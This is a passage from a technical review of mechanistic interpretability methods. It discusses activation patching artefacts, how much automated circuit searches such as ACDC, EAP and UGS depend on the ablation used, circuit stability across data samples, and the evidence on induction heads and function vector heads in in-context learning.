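| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping scored 0.82 to 1.00 for visible pathways. Some of this success follows from how the test was defined. A silent unit's usual range is zero, so clamping switches it off, which is nearly the same operation that Liu and Chen used to define a wrong-mechanism success. They regard the visible pathways as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the real test.

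Clamping was much less reliable on that test because no single neuron had an abnormal value to correct. The last column shows a variant that first moves each layer's activation onto a surface fitted to similar normal activations. This variant helped in most cases, but neither version worked on the gender task in GPT-2 or Qwen2.5-7B.

Individual results in GPT-2 call for some caution. When Liu and Chen repeated one configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and some AUROC scores changed by up to 0.21. Their main conclusions are based on averages over configurations and, for the larger models, on three random seeds.

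### DAS and the planted pathways

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that contained planted pathways. In every model on the gender task, the visible pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference for the new answer in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. These pathways were easier for gradient descent to use than the model's own mechanism. The corresponding share for in-range pathways was 6% to 25%.

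On the agreement task, the share for visible pathways was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment does not show how often trained models contain such shortcuts, because Liu and Chen inserted them deliberately.

They then penalised DAS for pushing later MLP activations away from their values on normal prompts with the intended answer. Unlike Grant and colleagues' penalty, this one applies after the patched site, where the pathways act. On GPT-2's gender task, it cut the share of successes that relied mainly on visible pathways from 98.5–100% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS could find the genuine mechanism once the shortcut was penalised. They did not test the penalty on the larger models.

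The penalty did not fix a variant called restricted DAS, in which Liu and Chen excluded the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions of greatest variation. If these directions contain the genuine signal, any remaining success must come from elsewhere. With visible pathways in GPT-2, restricted DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of gender prompts, always mainly through the pathways. In a separate set of runs, the penalty made successes rarer, but 92% to 100% of the remaining ones still used the pathways.

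### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen looked for the same problem in ordinary models by counting successes with an HPC score above 1. For full patches, mean-difference patches and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in any combination of model and task. These tests included the IOI task in three of the models.

Restricted DAS gave more mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded 24% to 33% of the time when only the original DAS direction and one direction of greatest variation were excluded. Yet none of the 2,232 successes across the three tasks crossed the line. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

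In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on the agreement task crossed it when one or four directions were excluded (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 on the gender task. All these cases came from patches at the last token in layer 20 and involved neurons that are normally active but had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because clamping can trigger compensation in later layers, and the model has no planted pathway to switch off as a check.

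A low count means little unless the test can detect the problem. A positive control applied the same cutoff to successes in the modified models that were known to come from the wrong mechanism. The cutoff caught 80% to 94% of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The results for ordinary models are therefore good evidence against heavy reliance on single neurons outside their range, at least on these tasks, but almost no evidence about abnormal combinations.

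The check also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and only every second MLP layer in the two largest models. It would miss a pathway that runs through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found signs of such pathways in unmodified models. They examined 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region where patching the whole residual stream had no significant positive effect. At 4,300 of these, patching only a DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole stream. Freezing the attention weights of later layers removed 75% of the total DAS effect at such places.

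The geometry resembles that of the MLP illusion. Let $a$ be the direction that most increases a later head's attention to the patched token, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations. For small changes, patching the whole activation changes the attention score by $a \cdot \Delta$, while patching only along a unit vector $d$ changes it by $(a \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. If $a$ and $\Delta$ are at right angles, patching the whole activation has no effect on the score, but patching along $d$ can change it by up to $\tfrac{1}{2}|a||\Delta|$, when $d$ lies halfway between them. Patching along $d$ never moves the activation further than patching the whole activation would, so the problem can't be detected from the size of the patch. Most of the effects were small. The median was 4% of the effect of changing the whole input, and few would have changed the model's answer alone.

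An intervention can mislead without producing an abnormal activation. In the example from Sutter and colleagues where patching a subject's gender changes "is" to "are", the patched activation may be one that the model normally reaches with a plural subject. Later neurons would then behave as they do on ordinary plural sentences, and clamping them would change nothing. The intervention would still mislead, because changing the subject from a man to a woman does not normally produce that activation.

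## Do automated searches find the same circuit under different interventions?

DAS can find a direction that affects the output when patched, even if the model normally makes little use of it. Automated circuit searches run a similar risk because they keep whichever edges score well under the chosen intervention. If a search that replaces activations with zeros returns different edges from one that uses corrupted activations, the intervention may be the reason. But the choice of prompts and errors in the search also change the result, so the difference has to be compared with the variation they cause.

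### How the searches choose edges

ACDC, the search by Conmy and colleagues, removes edges one at a time:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Start at the output. Take one edge leading into it, and make that edge carry its corrupted activation.
3. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
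4. Do the same for the other edges into that node, then move back to the next node.

The circuit consists of the edges that are still clean at the end. ACDC tests each edge after it has already corrupted others, so the order of testing can matter. If either of two edges can replace the other, ACDC drops the first one it tests and then has to keep the second. It is also slow, because it runs the model separately for each edge. The search that returned nine IOI heads took 8 minutes, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours.

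Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate runs by estimating each effect from a gradient, which assumes the metric changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the metric is the square of an activation that is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the metric from 4 to 0. The gradient at the clean value is 4, so EAP predicts a drop of $2 \times 4 = 8$, twice the actual drop.

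The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two prompts:

$$\Delta F \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial e}\bigg|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. Another version blends the activations instead of the token vectors. In the example, it finds an average gradient of 2 and predicts the correct drop of 4.

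Mask methods give each edge a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and let the edge carry

$$\alpha\, e_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \alpha)\, e_{\text{replacement}}$$

Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together so that few edges remain and the output stays close to the original. At the end, each mask is rounded to 0 or 1. Training may settle on blends that stop working after this rounding, so uniform gradient sampling (UGS), Li and Janson's method, stores a probability for each edge and draws the masks at random. An edge with a probability of 0.5 is fully on in 37.5% of draws, fully off in another 37.5%, and somewhere in between in the remaining 25%, which supply the gradients.

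| Method | State of the other edges during the test | Usual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Clean, except those already removed | Corrupted prompt |
| EAP | All clean | Corrupted prompt |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | All moving from corrupted to clean | Corrupted prompt |
| Masks | Many masked at once | Zeros, corrupted prompt, mean or learned constants |

### Corrupted activations or zeros

Conmy and colleagues ran three searches, first with corrupted activations and then with zeros. The searches were ACDC, subnetwork probing (a mask method) and head importance scoring (which resembles EAP). The table shows how well each search recovered published circuits over a range of thresholds, with KL divergence as the metric. Each cell gives the score with corrupted activations, then with zeros. A score of 1 is perfect.

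| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, edges | 0.869 / 0.539 | 0.823 / 0.486 | 0.789 / 0.792 |
| IOI, whole components | 0.880 / 0.458 | 0.842 / 0.605 | 0.668 / 0.671 |
| Greater-than, edges | 0.853 / 0.701 | 0.806 / 0.163 | 0.693 / 0.693 |
| Docstring, edges | 0.982 / 0.906 | 0.937 / 0.428 | 0.805 / 0.805 |

For whole components on IOI, replacing activations with zeros reverses the ranking of the search methods. ACDC falls from first place to last, and head importance scoring rises from last to first. For edges, subnetwork probing drops from second place to last on all three tasks, while ACDC loses first place only on IOI.

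Head importance scoring hardly changes. Its formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between clean and corrupted activations, or by the clean activation alone when the replacement is zero. These should usually give different rankings, but the scores on two tasks are identical to three decimal places, so both columns may have come from the same calculation.

The comparison also favours corrupted activations, because researchers found all three reference circuits mainly by patching in activations from other prompts. On the two compiled models, whose reference circuits assumed zero ablation, ACDC scored 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted activations and 1.000 on both with zero ablation. The scores therefore measure how well a search agrees with an earlier study, and using the same kind of intervention as that study tends to raise them.

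One docstring search gives a comparison that depends less on the reference. With the same threshold and with logit difference as the metric, ACDC kept 98 edges when it replaced activations with corrupted ones and 177 when it replaced them with zeros. The larger circuit was also worse, with a KL divergence of 3.35, compared with 0.67 for the smaller one. However, on a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, the search found the same two induction heads and the same previous token head with both interventions at one threshold. The main heads can therefore stay the same under a change of intervention that alters many edges elsewhere.

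Conmy and colleagues also ran the searches on networks with scrambled weights, which should not contain the circuit. Subnetwork probing and head importance scoring could still lower the KL divergence on these networks when they replaced activations with zeros. Subnetwork probing could also do so to some extent with corrupted activations. Both methods are therefore somewhat more likely to find circuits that do not exist. DAS similarly found a working direction in an MLP layer with random weights.

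### Can the ablation reverse a ranking of methods?

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper on CircuitKIT, that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. They cite Miller and colleagues, who do not report such a reversal. Miller and colleagues varied the ablation mainly to test fixed circuits, and on the compiled models all three search methods scored perfectly once the ablations matched. The IOI results of Conmy and colleagues are better evidence for the claim.

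CircuitKIT's own IOI results in GPT-2 small also support this. Seth and colleagues ran each search once and tested the resulting circuit twice, once by patching corrupted activations into the edges outside the circuit and once by setting the components outside it to zero. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run.

| Search method | Corrupted activations outside | Zeros outside |
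|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 |

CD-T rises from fourth place to first between the two tests, and EAP-GP, which averages gradients along a curved path, falls from joint first to fifth. The circuits were the same in both tests, so the searches cannot explain the change in ranking. The replacement value may not be the only cause, because one test acts on edges and the other on whole components. ACDC scores low partly because its edges had to be converted into a fixed number of components.

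### Searching with optimal ablation

ACDC and EAP cannot use optimal ablation directly, because the best constants change whenever the circuit changes, and retraining them for every candidate circuit would take too long. Mask methods such as UGS can train the constants and the masks together, so Li and Janson used UGS to search GPT-2 small under four kinds of ablation.

For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Mean and resample ablation can never give a lower loss than optimal ablation on the same circuit, so those two comparisons show only how large the gap is. Counterfactual ablation could have given a lower loss.

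The search method had a large effect on circuit size even when the intervention stayed the same. Under counterfactual ablation, UGS found an IOI circuit with 385 edges and a loss of 0.220. It had 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar loss. Two published circuits may therefore differ in size for reasons unrelated to their ablations.

Li and Janson also compared the optimised circuits with the ones researchers had found by hand:

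| Ablation | Reduction in loss, IOI | Reduction in loss, greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, same number of edges | 29% | 42% |
| Mean, resample or counterfactual, fewer edges | 84–85% | 70–84% |

Under optimal ablation, the manual circuits are fairly close to the best for their size, but under the other three ablations a smaller circuit can do far better. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits probably contain the important parts, so the other ablations must be penalising them for false signals from outside the circuit. This is plausible, but the IOI circuit had already failed its own completeness test. Constants trained separately for each circuit could also make up for missing edges, which would narrow the gap between good and mediocre circuits. These figures compare only size and loss, so they don't show how many edges the circuits share.

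### How much do circuits change when only the data change?

A difference between two edge lists means little if a fresh sample of prompts would have changed the list just as much. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both lists divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how consistently EAP-IG finds the same circuit in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks. For the main test, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each.

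| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Approximate share of edges in common | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 72% | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 88% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 15% |

The third column converts the index for two lists of equal length. Surprisingly, paraphrasing changes the circuits less than redrawing the same prompts does. But the rows are not fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, and the agreement circuits were among the least accurate.

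The instability starts with individual edges. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. With EAP's estimates, the variation was often larger than the average. Because of this variation, many edges near the cutoff will enter or leave the circuit by chance.

They also changed the replacement in a second model, this time Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the same version of EAP-IG throughout. The number of shared edges is calculated from the circuit sizes and Jaccard indices they reported. "Position mean" is a separate average for each token position.

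| Task | Replacements compared | Edges in each | Shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Corrupted prompt, mean | 16, 28 | 16 | 0.571 |
| Greater-than | Position mean, mean | 33, 28 | 14 | 0.298 |
| Agreement | Mean, corrupted prompt | 24, 25 | 24 | 0.960 |
| Agreement | Position mean, corrupted prompt | 22, 25 | 21 | 0.808 |
| IOI | Corrupted prompt, position mean | 7, 6 | 2 | 0.182 |
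| IOI | Mean, position mean | 7, 6 | 2 | 0.182 |

The first greater-than comparison has a Jaccard index of 0.571, about the same as the average bootstrap comparison. The index is below 1 only because the mean-ablation circuit has 12 more edges; it also contains every edge found with corrupted activations. The position mean caused a larger change, and its circuit was also less accurate.

The agreement and IOI circuits disagree with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so their overlap is weak evidence about the model's real mechanism. A better baseline would also come from the same model and task, since 0.561 is an average over all models and tasks. Given these limits, the greater-than result is not strong evidence that switching between a corrupted prompt and an overall mean changes the circuit more than resampling the data does.

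Changing how the edge scores were combined had a larger effect. When Méloux and colleagues used the median instead of the sum, the greater-than circuit found with corrupted activations had ten edges, only three of which were in the 28-edge mean-ablation circuit. With the sum, it had 16 edges, all of which were in that mean-ablation circuit.

They suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, though they describe the threshold as tentative. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, instead keep only the edges that survive resampling. They repeat the search on many random subsets of the prompts and keep an edge if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the results. With high statistical confidence, the decision then stays the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

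$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the chance of leaving out each prompt. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, the guarantee covers five changes. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.5$, it covers none, so a useful guarantee requires edges that keep turning up in small fractions of the data. On GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues removed up to 80% of the edges from EAP-IG circuits without losing accuracy. The guarantee applies to one search method with one intervention, and an edge can be stable because the intervention produces the same artefact every time.

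### Estimation errors and mixed templates

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu and colleagues trace part of the variation to EAP-IG itself. When it blends the inputs in equal steps, it gives every gradient the same weight, even if the activation moves a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by the activation's actual movement:

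$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x_k} (a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

In the earlier example, suppose the activation equals $2t^2$ when the input has moved a fraction $t$ of the way from corrupted to clean. EAP-IG averages the gradient over equal input steps, which gives 4/3, so it predicts a drop of about 2.67. With enough steps, CEAP gives the correct value of 4. Wu and colleagues prove that if the metric is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by their true patching effects, whereas EAP-IG may not.

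The tests compared CEAP and EAP-IG on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, using four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP's edge lists overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, while the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful. Some of the instability therefore comes from avoidable estimation error.

Wu and colleagues explain the changes under paraphrasing differently. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The index of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts does not necessarily contradict this result, because Méloux and colleagues left the agreement task out of that test.

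If different templates use different edges, a search on mixed prompts averages over several circuits. Changing the mix of templates could then change the circuit the search finds, even with a perfect estimator. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. Their conclusion follows only if the circuits for different templates do different things, and a lack of shared edges does not show that they do.

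### Different edges, same function

Two circuits can share no edges and still do the same job. For example, if a model can send a signal through either of two heads, one search might keep the route through the first head and another the route through the second, and both circuits would give the right answer. Circuits that share most of their edges can also behave differently. If a chain of ten edges loses one, the original and shortened edge lists have a Jaccard index of 0.9, but the shorter chain may not work at all.

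Researchers have to run circuits to find out whether they have the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for their copying task. They sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a mixed control set. They then ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

The models seem to copy rare and common tokens by the same mechanism, even though the circuits for different bands had different edges and those for rare tokens were larger. Edges found for only one band also helped on the others. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than equal accuracy, because different computations can produce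 the same answers.

Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. With one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and with another, it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pair. They first confirmed by ablation that six models used different groups of components for the two rules. The same procedure then found different edges and functions.

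The copying-task result covers only connections between whole components, so the models could still treat rare tokens differently at particular positions or in features inside a component. The test could also miss accuracy advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the prompts, but the same approach could compare interventions. An experimenter would find one circuit by replacing activations with zeros and another by replacing them with corrupted activations, then test each circuit under both interventions. If both circuits scored well under both interventions despite a low overlap, they would probably be interchangeable ways of producing the behaviour. If each worked only under the intervention used to find it, the two searches would have solved different tasks, as happened with the position edge in the compiled model X-Proportion.

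## Did induction heads hold up?

Researchers have found induction heads like those in the IOI circuit in many other transformers. When a text contains "A B … A", an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises B's logit, which makes the model more likely to repeat B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that such heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights.

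That is a much bigger claim than the claims that induction heads exist and complete repeated sequences, or that models need them to copy patterns from a prompt. The evidence for these two smaller claims has held up fairly well, but the conclusion about in-context learning changed when researchers measured it differently.

### How the mechanism works

Two heads in different layers usually share the work:

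1. At B, a previous token head attends to A and records in the residual stream that A came just before.
2. At the second A, the induction head's query represents the current token. Its key at B contains what the previous token head wrote there, so the two match and the induction head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B to the output.

This works for any A and B, even pairs that never occurred together in training. A normal one-layer transformer can't do it, because it has no earlier layer to copy information about the preceding token into B's position.

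Researchers can find induction heads by running a model on random tokens and looking at where its heads attend. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ tokens and scores each head by

$$I = \frac{A_{N+1,\,2} + A_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + A_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. Position $N+1$ repeats the token at position 1, for example, so an induction head there should attend to position 2. Olsson and colleagues use a similar "prefix matching" score, but they also require the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to.

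The weights provide a separate test. Olsson and colleagues multiplied the matrices on the route from a previous token head to a possible induction head:

$$W = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ determines what the previous token head passes on, and $W_{QK}$ compares that with the current token. Each entry of $W$ measures how strongly a given current token makes the head attend to positions that follow a given earlier token. The trace of $W$ sums the entries in which the two tokens are the same, so a large positive trace means that the head attends to positions that follow earlier copies of the current token. In small models without MLP layers, the trace agreed well with the scores from attention patterns.

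Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described another test in a comment published with the paper. Redwood replaced each head's attention in two-layer models with an idealised pattern and compared the result with ablating the head. For a previous token head, always attending to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For an induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The idealised patterns therefore describe the previous token head almost completely but leave out part of what the induction head does.

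Later work still finds induction heads. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the highest induction score in each of eight small models was between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) looks for heads whose behaviour depends on the particular context, without using ablation. Three induction heads ranked in its top twenty, including 5.5 and 6.9 from the IOI circuit. The previous token heads that feed them ranked near the bottom, presumably because a head that always attends one token back is easy to predict.

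The existence of induction heads is one of the best-supported results in this field. Attention patterns and weights both provide evidence for it without any ablation, and Redwood's experiments with idealised replacements also support it. ACDC found the same heads in a two-layer model with each of two replacement values.

However, the label "induction head" covers more than one mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some induction heads in GPT-2 work by position instead. In this version, an earlier head finds the previous A and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after it. In large models, researchers mostly identify induction heads by prefix matching alone. This can include the wrong heads, since Olsson and colleagues found a few in their larger models that match prefixes but lower the logit of the token they attend to. The survey *Understanding AI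 from the Inside* (2026) describes the two-head circuit as sufficient in a small two-layer model and the mechanism as more complex in larger ones.

### Are they needed for copying patterns?

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix matching scores in two larger models. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 10 or 31 of 1,024 heads. In one task, the prompt labelled sequences such as "P L P L" as "Foo" and random letters as "Bar", and the model had to label a new sequence.

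They replaced each head's output with zeros or with its mean over ordinary English text. In a third experiment, they left the heads running but blocked the attention that induction would produce, which in this task was attention to labels, line breaks and colons that had followed similar tokens. The table shows accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would give 50%.

| Intervention | Llama-3-8B, 1% of heads | Llama-3-8B, 3% | InternLM2-20B, 1% | InternLM2-20B, 3% |
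|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Induction heads, mean | 59.7 | 51.5 | 73.4 | 72.5 |
| Induction heads, zeros | 59.5 | 54.3 | 73.2 | 68.7 |
| Induction heads, attention blocked | 65.3 | 58.7 | 72.1 | 61.2 |
| Random heads, mean | 85.9 | 79.7 | 86.9 | 84.1 |
| Random heads, zeros | 90.3 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 84.1 |

The replacement value made little difference for the induction heads. It appears to matter more for the random heads in Llama, but Crosbie and Shutova chose those heads differently in the two experiments. For mean ablation, they took random heads from the same layers as the induction heads. For zero ablation, they took them from any layer except the last. Mean ablation is therefore the stricter comparison, and the induction heads still mattered far more than the random ones under it.

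Blocking the induction heads' attention pattern did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, and sometimes more. Crosbie and Shutova take this as evidence that the heads depend on that pattern. But a head's attention weights always sum to one, so a blocked head attends more to other tokens and writes different information into the residual stream. This false information may cause some of the damage in InternLM2-20B, which would make it a case of spoofing.

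The heads can also match patterns that are not literal repeats. In another task, the model had to label a fruit followed by an animal "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". None of the examples shared a word with the sequence it had to label. Mean-ablating 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, all of them induction heads, lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%, while ablating random heads lowered it only to 98.3%.

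Results on ordinary language tasks were weaker. Crosbie and Shutova report that ablating 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B removed 113% of the benefit of examples in classifying film reviews. That benefit was only 2.2 percentage points, because the model already scored 92.4% without examples. When they renamed the labels "Foo" and "Bar", so that the model had to learn them from the prompt, the same ablation lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 70.7%.

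Two later studies support the link to pattern copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads while models predicted artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing one induction head from Llama-3.1-8B hardly affected its ability to detect patterns, while removing more than three effectively disabled it.

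Removing a single head can therefore miss the effect. *Reading Without a Reader* zeroed only the top induction head in each model. This significantly reduced copying in three models from the OPT and Pythia families but had weak or insignificant effects in GPT-2 models, where other induction heads may have taken over, much as backup name movers do in IOI. The study also found that removing the MLP layer next to the head did at least comparable damage. Induction heads are necessary for much of this behaviour, but they are not the only necessary part. Crosbie and Shutova likewise note that their own experiments cannot rule out other mechanisms.

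### In-context learning as a fall in loss

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier it is for a model to predict late tokens than early ones. If $L_i$ is the average loss at position $i$, their score is, with the sign reversed so that higher is better,

$$T = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Later researchers call this the token-loss difference. In models with at least two layers, it rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, during the same short period when induction heads formed. One-layer models showed no such rise and formed no induction heads.

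This could be a coincidence of timing, since other abilities that depend on several layers might have formed then too. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. They mixed each head's key at position $j$ with its key at the position before:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. A head can then see what came before a token without help from a previous token head. One-layer models with this change did learn in context, and two-layer models did so earlier than usual.

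Their ablations gave stronger evidence. They ran the model normally and stored all its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every later head forced to keep its stored pattern. In a model without MLP layers, this removes exactly the terms that the head contributes to the output, apart from rescaling. Induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in these models.

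Freezing attention patterns during ablation partly determines which heads look important. A previous token head contributes mainly by influencing where the induction head attends, and the frozen patterns preserve that contribution even when the previous token head is ablated. The method can therefore make the induction head look important but not the previous token head it depends on. Olsson and colleagues also ran full zero ablations, in which attention could change, but based their main analysis on the frozen version.

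The evidence was also weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in models with up to six layers. They considered the results strong evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models without MLP layers, but only suggestive for small models with them. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and explicitly called their claim about large models a hypothesis. They based it on the timing in training and on examples. In the largest model, some induction heads also helped with translation or attended to earlier examples of the same category.

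Removing most of the other heads raised the score $T$, although it made the model worse. An ablation changes $T$ by the increase in loss at token 50 minus the increase at token 500, so a head that matters more for early tokens looks harmful. The score was also about 0.4 for every model past the abrupt rise, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Larger models are much better at learning tasks from examples, so the score does not measure that ability well.

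### Function vector heads

Most researchers now use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems and the model has to solve another. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared how much induction heads and another type of head contribute to this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

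Function vector heads carry a summary of the task. Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding the summed outputs of such heads to a model's activations can make it perform the task without any examples. An "antonym" vector, for instance, makes the model produce antonyms. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then restored one head to its average output $\bar a$ on correct prompts for that task:

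$$S_{FV} = M(p', \bar a)[y] - M(p')[y]$$

where $p'$ is the shuffled prompt and $[y]$ picks out the model's score for the right answer.

In seven of the models, none of the 2% of heads with the highest function vector scores were among the 2% with the highest induction scores. In the other models, the two groups overlapped by only 5% to 15%. But the scores were related, since in most models a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

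Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some function vector heads. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated each ablation while leaving the top 2% of heads of the other type intact.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, no control for overlap | Falls more than for random heads | Not the main comparison |
| Induction heads, sparing function vector heads | About the same as for random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Falls more than for function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters |
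| Function vector heads, sparing induction heads | Falls substantially, especially in large models | Falls less than for induction heads in those models |

In the smallest model, both types had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. In models below 160 million parameters, neither type affected the token-loss difference more than random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues found strong effects in small models. The two studies used different models and ablations, and neither study explains the discrepancy.

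The replacement values do not explain why few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference point to different heads:

| Study | Model size | Replacement values |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 1 to 6 layers | Zeros, with later attention frozen or free |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 8 and 20 billion parameters | Mean over ordinary text; zeros |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 70 million to 7 billion parameters | Mean over few-shot prompts; zeros; output of another random head |

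Yin and Steinhardt got the same main result on few-shot accuracy with all three replacements. They consider the metric the most important reason for the disagreement with earlier work, followed by the overlap between the two types and the size of the models.

### Why the two measures disagree

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mean ablation, with the control for overlap, in three models built to the same 3-billion-parameter design. One was a conventional transformer, one started with few layers and duplicated some of them during training, and one applied the same block of layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads harmed the token-loss difference more.

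They also measured how much the loss increased at each position after removing 9% of the heads. The increase levelled off after the early tokens for function vector heads but kept growing with position for induction heads. This largely explains the disagreement, because the token-loss difference cancels any damage that is the same at both positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing function vector heads adds 0.30 to the loss at both token 50 and token 500, while removing induction heads adds 0.05 at token 50 and 0.20 at token 500. The token-loss difference then stays the same in the first case and falls by 0.15 in the second, although removing function vector heads did more damage at both positions.

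Much as in this example, function vector heads remained more important than induction heads in the conventional model, even for late tokens. In the other two models, induction heads eventually became more important for late tokens. A high score on the token-loss difference therefore shows that a head becomes more useful as the text gets longer, but not that it matters most for predicting late tokens.

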